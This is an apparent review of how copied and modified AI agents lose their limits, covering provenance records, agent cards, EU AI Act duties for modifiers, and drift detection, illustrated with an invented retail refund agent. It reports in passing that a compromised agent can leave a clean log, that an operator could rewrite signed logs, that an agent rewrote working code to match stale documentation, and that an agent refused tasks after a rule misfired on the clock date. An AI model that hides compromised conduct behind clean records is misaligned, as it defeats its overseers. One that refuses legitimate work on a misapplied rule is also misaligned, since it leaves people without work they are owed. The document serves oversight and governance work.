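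There are few figures on how widely provenance records are used. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs in June 2026, and they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally. Liu and Tsai found that 19 of 198 model repositories listed which release of the compression software had been used. Nobody appears to have counted how many working agents have a signed record of their parts or their limits.

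### Records of what an agent did

A bill of materials lists an agent's components. It can't show whether the gift-shop agent ever used a customer's messages to choose people for a discount, because that requires a record of the agent's actions.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends W3C PROV to produce a provenance record while the agent works. A developer adds a line of code to each tool, and the software records every use of the tool, including its inputs, outputs and the person or program responsible. It also records each prompt sent to the model and each reply, and links them to the tool call they influenced.

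The researchers demonstrated it on a simplified version of a planned system for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an agent chooses the settings for the next one, so one bad choice can affect many later layers. When a choice looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the model's reply, the prompt and the sensor data, and forward to every layer it affected.

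The first version of the software stores only an identifier and a name for the agent itself. An investigator could read the prompt behind a decision, including any limits in it, but couldn't tell from this record which version of the agent was running or who had last edited it. The underlying design allows for version and configuration details, so a developer could add the hash of a composition record there. That would connect an action to the exact text the agent was using.

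Most agents already running have no such instrumentation. In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the connections between these agents' tool calls from an ordinary log. Their program builds a graph in which each tool call is an activity and each input or output is an entity. If a later call contains an identifier, such as a file name, that an earlier call returned, the program records a definite link. If the two calls only share similar values, it records a possible link, which a language model may help to refine. The graph keeps these kinds of evidence separate, so a reader can see which links are inferred.

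This could help to enforce the data rule. Suppose the refund agent reads message 5512 and later adds its sender to a discount list. If the call that adds the sender includes the message number, the log contains a definite link between a private message and a marketing list. But if the agent acts only on a memory that the customer sounded unhappy, the link is an inference, and a manager should treat it as a reason to ask questions. The method is also largely untested. The researchers had labelled 234 links in ten logs by hand and described the first results as promising, but were still working on a full evaluation.

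An accurate record of an agent's actions can still fail to show a problem. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent after someone has replaced one of its dependencies with a malicious version. It logs in correctly, requests only permitted actions and leaves a perfect log, which they call "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, identifies a similar weakness in records of decisions. If a model wrongly decides that a policy applies, the record will preserve the mistake.

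Kainan and Hershman want to join the two kinds of record. When an agent finishes a piece of code, their system would sign a statement that names the finished change, the agent's software and the person accountable, and includes hashes of the session logs. They propose this format but don't report using it. Several fields are optional, including the models' names, the tools and the policies that the agent was given. A record could therefore satisfy the format without showing whether the agent was ever given its limits.

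The party that keeps a log may also be able to change it. Oswal and Cadeddu's product signs each log entry and links it to earlier ones by hash, but they concede that an operator who controls both the database and the signing system could rewrite the log and sign it again. A customer would notice only by comparing the log with a copy exported earlier. They also found that one of their own checking programs had verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready.

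### Who pays for the records

The team that builds or edits an agent does most of the work of documenting it, but much of the benefit goes to later adopters and customers. The gift-shop team gains little from recording that it deleted a data rule. That record would save the marketplace team time and would most benefit the customers whose messages are at stake, but neither group has any say in whether the gift-shop team writes it. An adopter can change this by refusing agents without a record, provided it can get a similar agent elsewhere or belongs to the same company.

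Keeping provenance records for text could take little extra work. A team that keeps its prompts and skills in Git already has hashes, dates, editors and changed lines. It would still have to add the parent version, the list of constraints and somebody's approval. Signatures matter less between teams that share a protected repository than between companies.

Recording everything an agent does takes more work. Oswal and Cadeddu report that an agent connected to their control system needs several times as much code as the same agent without it, although later agents can reuse most of that code. Their system also has to approve each action in advance, so not all of the extra code is for logging. Detailed logs can also create a privacy problem, since a complete record of the refund agent's work would contain the customer messages that the data rule is meant to protect.

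Such records can save a company work. In a small synthetic test, Salas's system recorded which tasks had relied on which version of a policy. After the policy changed, it repeated 3 tasks instead of all 18. A retailer could use the same kind of record to find refunds its agents had approved under an outdated fraud list.

Strict requirements can also stop legitimate work. Salas tested a rule that blocked decisions unless certain supporting documents were present. On synthetic cases prepared separately from the rule, it blocked every case, including the complete ones. A company that rejected every agent with an imperfect record might see the same result, which would give its teams a reason to work around the check.

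Sharing provenance records between companies is harder without a standard for what they should contain. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if customers demand records before agreeing on their contents, vendors will have to present similar data in many different forms and are likely to oppose the requirement. Many large AI developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. Similarly, a builder that keeps its system prompt confidential can publish a hash of it, but an adopter can't use the hash to find out which rules are missing from the prompt.

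Friedman and Leiserson recommend that governments first require vendors to keep an internal inventory while industry and public agencies agree on a shared minimum. Their model legislation allows 540 days to define that minimum and another 180 to write it into procurement rules, about two years in total. The fields they propose cover models and datasets, so a buyer who wanted to know which limits an agent had inherited would have to ask separately.

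## What should documentation pass on, and who answers for a modified agent?

A signed record can show a buyer that a line is missing from an agent's prompt, but not what the agent was for, what its builders tested or whom to ask about a rule. AI developers have had the model card for such explanations since 2018, but it describes a single model and has no place for many of the limits a copied agent can lose. Even a good card doesn't settle who is responsible once another company has changed the agent. EU law will sometimes assign that responsibility to the company that made the change, though not before December 2027.

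### From model cards to agent cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages about it. The card names the tasks and users the developers had in mind. It also lists uses that are out of scope, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The developers then describe the data and measures they used to test the model, and they report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. The card also gives the model's version, how it differs from earlier ones and where to send questions, and it ends with caveats.

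A model card has no fields for tools or permissions, because a model alone has neither. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) knew of no comparable format for agents except the "agent cards" in their *2025 AI Agent Index* and its 2024 predecessor. The 2025 cards have 45 fields, which cover an agent's tools and memory, when it needs a person's approval and how to stop it. These cards describe finished products to outsiders. A team that copies an agent also needs to know which version it was copied from, each limit on the agent, the reason for that limit and the name of somebody who can change it.

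The payments team's card for its refund agent might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests from the online shop |
| Out of scope | Marketing; refunds for other businesses |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Version and parent | 1.4; no parent, built by the payments team |
| Tools | Order lookup, customer messages, single-refund tool |
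| Permissions | Read online-shop orders and messages; pay refunds |
| Approval point | A supervisor approves every refund above $200, whichever tool pays it. Reason: company policy on larger payments |
| Data constraint | Use messages and order history only for the refund at hand. Reason: customers have not agreed to other uses |
| Takeover constraint | Hold the refund if the account shows a listed sign of theft. Reason: thieves claim refunds on stolen accounts. The payments team updates the list |
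| Card constraint | Pay only to the original card. The payment service enforces this, so another service may not |
| Evaluation | 400 past claims, single refunds only, on the model named in the settings. Used to decide on release in the online shop |
| Known limits | Nobody has tested batches of refunds |
| Changes approved in advance | New signs of theft; an approval threshold anywhere from $100 to $300 |

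With this card, the gift-shop team would have seen why the data rule existed before cutting it. The marketplace team would have known that the list of signs changes. The subscriptions team would have read that the $200 limit applies to every tool, although the prompt mentions only one.

One weakness of cards is that the agent works from its prompt and never sees the card. The two can therefore contradict each other, and a team that edits one has to remember to update the other. Software could fill in the tools and permissions from the agent's settings, but people would still have to write the purpose and the reasons, which an adopter can't recover from the files.

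### How much developers write down

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Developers there document technical details far more reliably than limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards from the site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. Many mentioned safety tests and limitations, but few described them in depth.

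*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a program to extract standard fields for about 98,000 models. It found a licence for 73.1% of them, technical limitations for 16.7%, a safety risk assessment for 9.8% and an intended use for none. The last result probably reflects the program more than the model cards, since other researchers easily find cards that describe an intended use. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), for instance, a keyword search of cards for 18 popular models found a discussion of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Popular models may have better cards than most, but the sample is tiny, and a keyword search can't show whether a warning is specific enough to be useful.

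Agent developers disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for information on 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent), they found no public information. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no internal safety test results.

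Someone may have run a test even where the entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues counted only public information, and a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The gaps were largest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. These platforms often leave it to the customer to set up optional safeguards. On HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business creates an agent by filling in a template. Neither company could write a complete card alone, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model.

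### Cards and licences across generations

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked them into family trees. About two thirds of the models had a model card, with a median length of roughly 238 words. Models derived from another model almost always had a card, but on average it was only about half as long as the parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of them.

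A shorter card isn't necessarily worse. If a developer changes one thing about a model and links to the parent's card, a single paragraph may be enough. Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length, not whether they kept warnings about out-of-scope uses, so their result can't show how many of those warnings were dropped.

Their findings on licences are more relevant to that question, because some licences restrict what people may do with a model. The licence differed in 15.0% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models. Most changes went from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a Gemma derivative's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those provisions.

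A new label doesn't necessarily cancel the old terms, so a later user could unknowingly break a restriction that the page doesn't mention. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Carelessness may also contribute, for example if a developer starts from a template with a permissive licence already filled in.

Long chains still account for a minority of model use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models that developers had derived in two or more rounds. Skills can be copied through many more generations, and the web design guidelines reached 12. Skills also come with less documentation, since adopters often delete the author and licence.

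### Why a copied card can mislead

The opposite mistake is to keep the parent's card unchanged. The purpose and warnings it lists may still be useful, but its test results describe a different agent. Suppose the subscriptions team copies the refund agent's files and its card, which lists an evaluation on 400 claims. Nobody has run the new batch tool on any of those claims, but a manager who sees the result under the subscriptions agent's name will probably assume somebody has.

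Replacing only the model can have the same effect. A card that reported Kicker's clean results on GPT-5.6 Sol would be badly wrong for a copy that ran the same prompt on Qwen3-14B.

A team also can't assemble a reliable card from separate test results for the model, the filter and the tools. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that components can strengthen or cancel each other's effects, while each company usually sees only the components it manages. They give the hypothetical example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a reply. A passing moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though every component might have passed its own tests. The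 refund agent has a similar structure, with a model, a fraud skill and a payment service from different teams.

Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. This rule is easy to apply to a kettle with a new handle but harder to apply to an agent, because changing one instruction can affect conduct that seems unrelated. xAI found this when instructions about tone led Grok to post antisemitic replies.

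An adopter could keep the old results but label each one "parent version 1.4, not rerun". The original team can also help by recording what each test was for. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating which decision an evaluation informs and which uses of the results readers should avoid. The subscriptions team would have known that it needed a new test if the original results had included the note "Supports release for single refunds; do not rely on it for batches".

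*EvalCards* (2025) adds that a report should separate evidence about a model from the properties of the service around it. For a forked agent, this would prevent people from substituting the model developer's safety results for tests of the agent.

### When the company that changes a system becomes its provider

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the current text of the law on this point, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

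1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains when a modification is substantial. The change must not have been foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

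The original provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An adopter would look for much the same things on a good card. The amendment also introduced fines for failing to provide this help.

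The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore avoid the work with one sentence in its terms, leaving the adopter with a provider's duties and little information. But the vendor's own system may already count as high-risk, which is a separate question. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms isn't enough to avoid that classification if the vendor's marketing or examples promote them, according to a summary by datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

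None of these duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### One redeployment, and some harder ones

Suppose a software company sells retailers an agent that sorts customer messages by urgency. One retailer's personnel department copies it, connects it to job applications and rewrites the prompt to rank the applicants. Because ranking applicants is a listed high-risk purpose and sorting customer messages is not, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only one page of text and one connection.

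If the department starts using the agent in March 2028, the retailer must first assess it against the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The software company must hand over what it knows about the agent's failures, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses. If the department starts in March 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to the agent only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. This gives companies a reason to deploy early and then avoid any change that looks significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

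Schnurr works through several other cases, and many of them have no clear answer:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A company builds a tool that ranks applicants on top of a general-purpose chat system | The company becomes the provider |
| A retailer uses an approved hiring tool for internal promotions and adds staff records and video analysis | Probably a substantial modification |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, although different people may reach the shortlist |
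| Personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves | Unclear |
| A general-purpose agent drifts into hiring work as part of a wider task | Unclear, because nobody chose that purpose |

Article 25 doesn't fit the last case well because it assumes that a company changed the system's purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This coverage helps classify the system but doesn't determine whether its builder or its user should answer for it.

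The retailer's forks of the refund agent would not trigger Article 25. Handling refunds isn't a listed purpose, and every team belongs to the same company, so there is no second company to take over the duties. EU data-protection law still applies to the gift shop's use of customers' messages, but the retailer has to decide itself which team is responsible for each copy.

The retailer could borrow the Act's approach. A team that changes an agent's purpose, tools or constraints would own the result and have to get it approved. The team it copied from would have to hand over the agent's card and disclose any failures it knows about. The retailer should probably also require the team making the changes to tell the original team about them. Schnurr finds that the Act does not directly oblige a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, so a provider that later discovers a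 fault may not know which modified copies to warn about.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

If every change needed a new approval, teams would put off corrections as well as risky edits. The Act allows for planned changes by not treating a change as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) applies this to systems that continue to learn while in use. The provider has to document the expected changes beforehand, and the system has to stay within those limits.

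The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application, but it normally can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

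An important difference is who checks the plan. The European Union notes in the July amendment that, among the purposes listed in the AI Act, only biometrics currently involves outside assessors, so the provider of a hiring tool would assess its own plan. The provider can choose a narrow range of permitted changes, which is easier to test, or a wide one, which spares its customers a new assessment when they adjust the tool but makes the approval mean little if it is too wide.

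The refund agent's card lists new signs of theft and thresholds from $100 to $300 as changes the operations director has already approved. The payments team could have sent its new sign to the marketplace team without another meeting. Deleting the data rule or adding the batch tool would have needed a decision, because neither is on the list. Approving changes in advance works best for adjustments to an existing job. Redeployment usually means a new job, which the director can't sensibly approve before knowing what it is.

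A change can also stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system's developers had tested it with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. A plan should therefore also name the systems that depend on the one it covers.

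### Many small edits

Small edits can add up to a substantial change in an agent. Suppose the approved refund agent misses 2% of claims from stolen accounts, and the team accepts any edit that raises this figure by at most one percentage point. Ten accepted edits could raise it to 12%. If the team compared each new version with the approved one instead of the previous one, it would reject the second edit.

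A change of purpose can be just as gradual, and error rates won't reveal it. The agent might first offer a voucher when a refund is late, then offer vouchers to customers who sound unhappy, then choose which customers receive a discount. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but a reviewer who compared the final version with the original card would find that the agent now does marketing, which the card lists as out of scope.

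Schnurr proposes that regulators consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. Routine updates would otherwise stay outside the rules. Apple, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from light rules supported the series in which the paper appeared or commented on it, and Schnurr warns that such a check would add to companies' costs. Still, one review after every ten edits costs less than ten reviews. But the agent may do harm before the tenth edit, so adding a tool or deleting a constraint should still need approval at once.

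### Agents without an owner

Ownerless agents like those Microsoft found have nobody to carry out periodic reviews. The AI Act's duties fall on the company, so they don't end when an employee leaves, but there may be nobody left who knows that the agent exists or why it has its limits.

That is why the refund agent's card lists the role of head of payments rather than a particular person. A company could also include agents in its normal procedure for departing staff. Each agent would pass to the leaver's manager until someone accepted responsibility for it, and if nobody did by a deadline, it would lose its permission to act.

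Taking away that permission can be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents in their index, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If an agent uses the departed employee's own login, closing that account may stop it in the middle of a task. A company should find out how to stop an agent before it needs to. For the refund agent, requiring a person to approve every payment would be a less disruptive first step than shutting it down, because customers would still get their money.

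The missing owner may also be upstream, since whoever wrote a public skill may have lost interest years ago and usually has no contract with the adopter. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information they will provide, but it exempts tools and components published under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose models. A team that builds a high-risk agent from public skills therefore can't use this rule to demand an explanation from the people who wrote them. The team has to work out what each inherited limit protects and name one of its own people to answer for it.

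## How can a team tell that a running agent no longer matches what was approved?

Whoever is responsible for an agent needs to find out when somebody changes it. People who run servers have had this problem for decades. They write down how each machine should be set up and regularly compare the machine with that description. The same comparison works well for an agent's tools, permissions and prompt, but poorly for a hosted model or for memory. It also can't reveal that a correctly configured agent is now working in a different environment.

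### How server teams find drift

Server teams use the term "configuration drift" for a growing difference between a machine's approved setup and its actual one. The usual remedy goes back to CFEngine, a program Mark Burgess began writing at the University of Oslo in 1993. An administrator declares the state a machine should be in, for example that only two named people can log in. The program regularly checks the machine and corrects any differences. A team can also choose to receive an alarm and leave the repair to a person.

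Companies that rent cloud servers often declare the servers' desired state in code, most commonly with a tool called Terraform. Drift can begin when the provider first creates a server, if a fault leaves out a setting without reporting an error, according to *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift. It can also begin later, when engineers bypass the declared setup and don't copy their changes back into the code. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a large cloud provider for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* and found that engineers do this to fix an outage, try out settings or debug a live system.

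Terraform detects changes to the resources it manages, but not new resources created outside it. Similarly, a check that only confirms that an agent's ten approved tools are unchanged will miss an eleventh. To find it, the check has to query the live system for everything the agent can use.

A difference between the running state and the declared state also doesn't show which one is wrong. An emergency fix may be correct, in which case restoring the declared state would bring back the outage. Yang and colleagues built a system that reads the provider's log of changes, infers what the engineer intended and updates the declaration to match. In 372 drift scenarios created from five real projects, its first update was correct 80% of the time on average, compared with 49% for an ordinary Claude agent. This is useful for servers but risky for an agent's limits, because if somebody deleted a constraint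 without permission, the system would delete it from the approved version too.

Research on infrastructure code is fairly young. Rahman, Mahdavi-Hezaveh and Williams (2018), in *Where Are The Gaps?*, found studies of tools, uses and testing, but saw a need for more work on defects and security flaws. Frequent checks for drift raise many unimportant alarms. *Demo* (2026), a short paper on a tool called tfdrift, reports that ranking differences by severity reduced this noise by 73% without losing coverage of security problems. An agent's owner needs a similar ranking, because a prompt's hash changes whether someone corrects a typo or deletes a constraint.

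### The same comparison for an agent

| Part of the agent | What a team can compare | How exact the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Full list of live tools, with their descriptions and settings | Exact, but a tool can change its behaviour behind the same definition |
| Permissions | Rights recorded in the systems that grant them | Exact, if the check covers every login the agent can use |
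| Prompt, context files and skills | Hash of the text the model receives | Exact for the wording only |
| Hooks and other outside checks | Hash of the code, and whether it is switched on | Exact |
| Hosted model | Name and version that the provider reports | Covers only the label |
| Memory | Notes that contradict a limit | Needs judgement, because memory is supposed to change |
| Retrieved documents | List of sources the agent may search | Exact for the list, not for the contents |

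Suppose an engineer raises the approval threshold in the refund agent's live prompt from $200 to $2,000 to clear a queue, then forgets to change it back. That night, a program compares the prompt's hash with that of the approved file, finds a mismatch and sends the changed line to the head of payments. Since the director approved only thresholds between $100 and $300, the program could also restore the $200 limit immediately. If someone had lowered the threshold to $50 instead, it would be better to ask first, because restoring $200 would loosen the limit.

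The program has to check what the model receives as well as the file on disk. For example, Claude Code can skip an unchanged AGENTS.md if a developer has added a private file. For a copied agent, the approved text is still the upstream version plus any authorised changes.

Memory and retrieved documents are harder to check because they have no fixed approved state. The refund agent might save the note "supervisor says large refunds are fine this week" and still follow it a month later. Or an employee might change 30 days to 90 on the internal returns policy page that the agent reads. The hash of the agent's prompt would stay the same in both cases. A team can reduce the problem by treating any document that sets a limit as part of the configuration and requiring approval for edits to it.

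### A reference model and a cloud provider's advice

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) proposes a general scheme for tracking all these parts. Each prompt, tool, skill, model or policy is a "configuration item". Nobody can edit an existing version of an item, so every change creates a new one. A baseline is a fixed list of the exact versions that make up one release. Records of a run refer to those versions, so a team can tell which prompt an agent was using when it made a particular payment.

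The scheme also works out what else a change might affect. Suppose a customer-service agent passes claims to the refund agent, which uses the fraud skill. If somebody changes the skill, the software marks it as changed, then marks the refund agent as affected, and then the customer-service agent. If ι<sub>k</sub> is the list of every item's impact state after k passes, each pass computes

ι<sub>k+1</sub> = Prop(ι<sub>k</sub>),

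where Prop passes the mark along each dependency that the company has set to carry it. The software stops when a pass changes nothing. This always happens eventually, because there are finitely many items and a pass never lowers a mark. A mark doesn't mean that the agent has failed, only that somebody should reassess it. The company has to supply its own rule for deciding whether a marked agent may keep running.

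Quessada-Vial ran 27 scenarios on each of three frameworks for building agents, and every result matched the specification. This is good evidence that the software does what the scheme describes, but the expected results also came from the scheme. In a separate 13-item system built to include indirect dependencies, checking only direct dependencies found six of the nine affected items, while repeated passes found all nine. In nine further cases, the scheme reduced the number of items to inspect by 62% to 85%. Quessada-Vial didn't measure how much time this would save or how often the scheme would catch an unapproved change in a working agent.

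The tests also showed that CrewAI, one of the frameworks, doesn't expose its whole structure to outside software, so a developer has to declare part of it by hand. A comparison could then report a match because the declaration is unchanged, even if the live system has changed.

In *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that a team keep its approved infrastructure in version-controlled code, automatically compare the live system with that code, and log who makes each change. If the approved settings exist only in a wiki, drift detection "has nothing to compare against". These automatic tools often don't cover prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, so AWS recommends keeping those in a separate versioned store and requiring a written reason and a sign-off for any change to the live agent.

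The guidance also recommends taking regular snapshots of the development, test and live versions and investigating any unexplained difference. This can reveal drift that has built up over months. It would miss a constraint that somebody deleted from all three, so a team should also compare each version with the approved one. AWS rates the risk of not following its advice as high but gives no measurements, and it sells several of the services it recommends. The advice is sensible because it applies a long-established method, but no published evidence shows how many lost constraints it would catch.

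### Six weeks of failures in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records drift in daily use in detail, although it covers only one person's system. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept job applications, language study and deadlines in a repository of text files, which three AI agent tools edited every day under shared rules. Over six weeks in September and October 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged repeatable failures and added a written rule or an automatic check in response to many of them.

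Of the 118 failures in the log, 48 (41%) were stale documentation, meaning statements that were no longer true. But 35 of the 48 were found on a single day, when two AI audits searched the whole repository. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures (16%). The share therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searches for it.

Each automatic check stopped the kind of staleness it covered, but another kind appeared within one to nine days. After a check was added for files that have to change together, the stated numbers of skills and scripts went out of date, and then so did references to retired scripts. One hook also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and it missed some forms of a command it should have stopped. A length limit on the main rule file moved rules into skills, but the total rule text still tripled.

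Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested how well an AI audit finds stale statements. Three Claude models each audited the same snapshot three times; it contained 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found an average of 50% of the real stale statements per run. In every run of every model, at least 93% of the reported problems were genuine. A team can therefore mostly trust the problems such an audit reports, but a report of no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

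Running the audit again helps less than one might expect. Three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the statements, but would have found about 87% if each run had missed statements at random. All nine runs across the models missed the same 12 of the 47 statements. The 50% figure may be too high for new problems, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

The audits were best at finding contradictions between current files. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 statements that another current file contradicted, but only two of the five that could be recognised solely from the repository's history. An auditor checking inherited limits therefore needs the approved version as well as the current files. The gift shop's prompt lacks the data rule, but nothing else in the shop's files contradicts the prompt, so an auditor could not detect the omission from those files alone.

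### Do the old fixes still matter?

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each replay used two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added, and the agent tried the original task three times in each.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
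| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that deletes unsaved work | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Three of the four failures the replay could test did not recur even without their fix, but the automatic check on skill counts was still needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests that newer models may no longer make some of the mistakes that old rules address, while documentation keeps going out of date because the files around it change.

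This is weak evidence for deleting any particular rule. A failure that happens in 30% of attempts has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in three runs. The original failures also happened on other models, so the newer model isn't the only possible explanation. In the cover-letter test, both copies contained a written ban on the dash. In the dangerous-command test, no run tried to use the command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the reversed-decision test removed a written rule and then put the agent in the situation the rule was for.

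The 30 sessions replaying failures took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. This approach suits rules about an agent's habits better than rules that protect customers, such as the refund agent's data rule.

### How accurate are instruction files in public projects?

Most references in public instruction files are correct, but many files contain at least one that isn't. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) examined functions, files and libraries that were named in a project's instruction file and present in its code when that file was first saved, and checked whether they were still in the code. Only 1.27% of the names had disappeared, but 23.0% of the 356 projects had at least one that had. One of the researchers inspected 50 of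 the flagged names and found that 32 were outdated references.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 41,090 file and folder paths and, after a manual review of a sample, estimated that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of the wrong paths had been wrong from the start. When a correct path became outdated, somebody fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit that moved the code. Most of the rest stayed wrong for months.

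Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, reports a much higher rate of broken paths for 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub. In the median instruction file that named any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of them were broken, depending on what counts as a path. Much of the difference is probably due to the method, because this count includes files that a program generates later and file names given without a folder. Projects had made a median of 229 commits since their instruction file last changed. But files that had gone more commits without a change did not contain more broken paths, so a file's age is a poor guide to whether its paths still work.

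Rules about the structure of the code were less reliable than paths. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. One project banned a library from its business code, which already imported it 107 times. Such a rule may describe a goal the team is working towards, so a program that compared it with the code would raise an alarm even though nothing had drifted.

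Some teams neglect these files more than others. Most files in the company repositories mentioned earlier never changed, but in the 100 popular projects that dos Santos and colleagues sampled, only 24 files had never changed, although all 24 projects were still active. *Agent READMEs* reports that 67.0% of instruction files for Claude Code had changed in more than one commit. Editing a file doesn't guarantee that it is consistent. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed 16 cases of contradictory instructions, such as instructions to put the same new component in two different folders.

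A simple script can help by warning the agent at the start of each session if code has recently changed but the document describing it has not. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project that added such a script after outdated documents had misled agents at least twice.

Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence also stopped one agent, Codex CLI, from rewriting working code to fit an outdated file, which it had done in 20 of 80 runs. This is a good default for coding style but a poor one for limits. In the project with the banned library, where the code already had 107 imports of it, an agent given that sentence would probably add another.

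### When everything matches but the setting has changed

The main objection to relying on these comparisons is that an agent can match its approved configuration exactly and still no longer do what the approval was meant to ensure. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays contain an accidental example. The agent worked in a copy of the repository from an earlier date but read the current date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines in the files looked imminent. Because one of its rules was to stop and ask before doing non-essential work close to a deadline, it declined to carry out the task in all six runs of the test about overestimated task times. The files were the ones chosen for the test, but the clock's date triggered a rule that would otherwise have had no effect.

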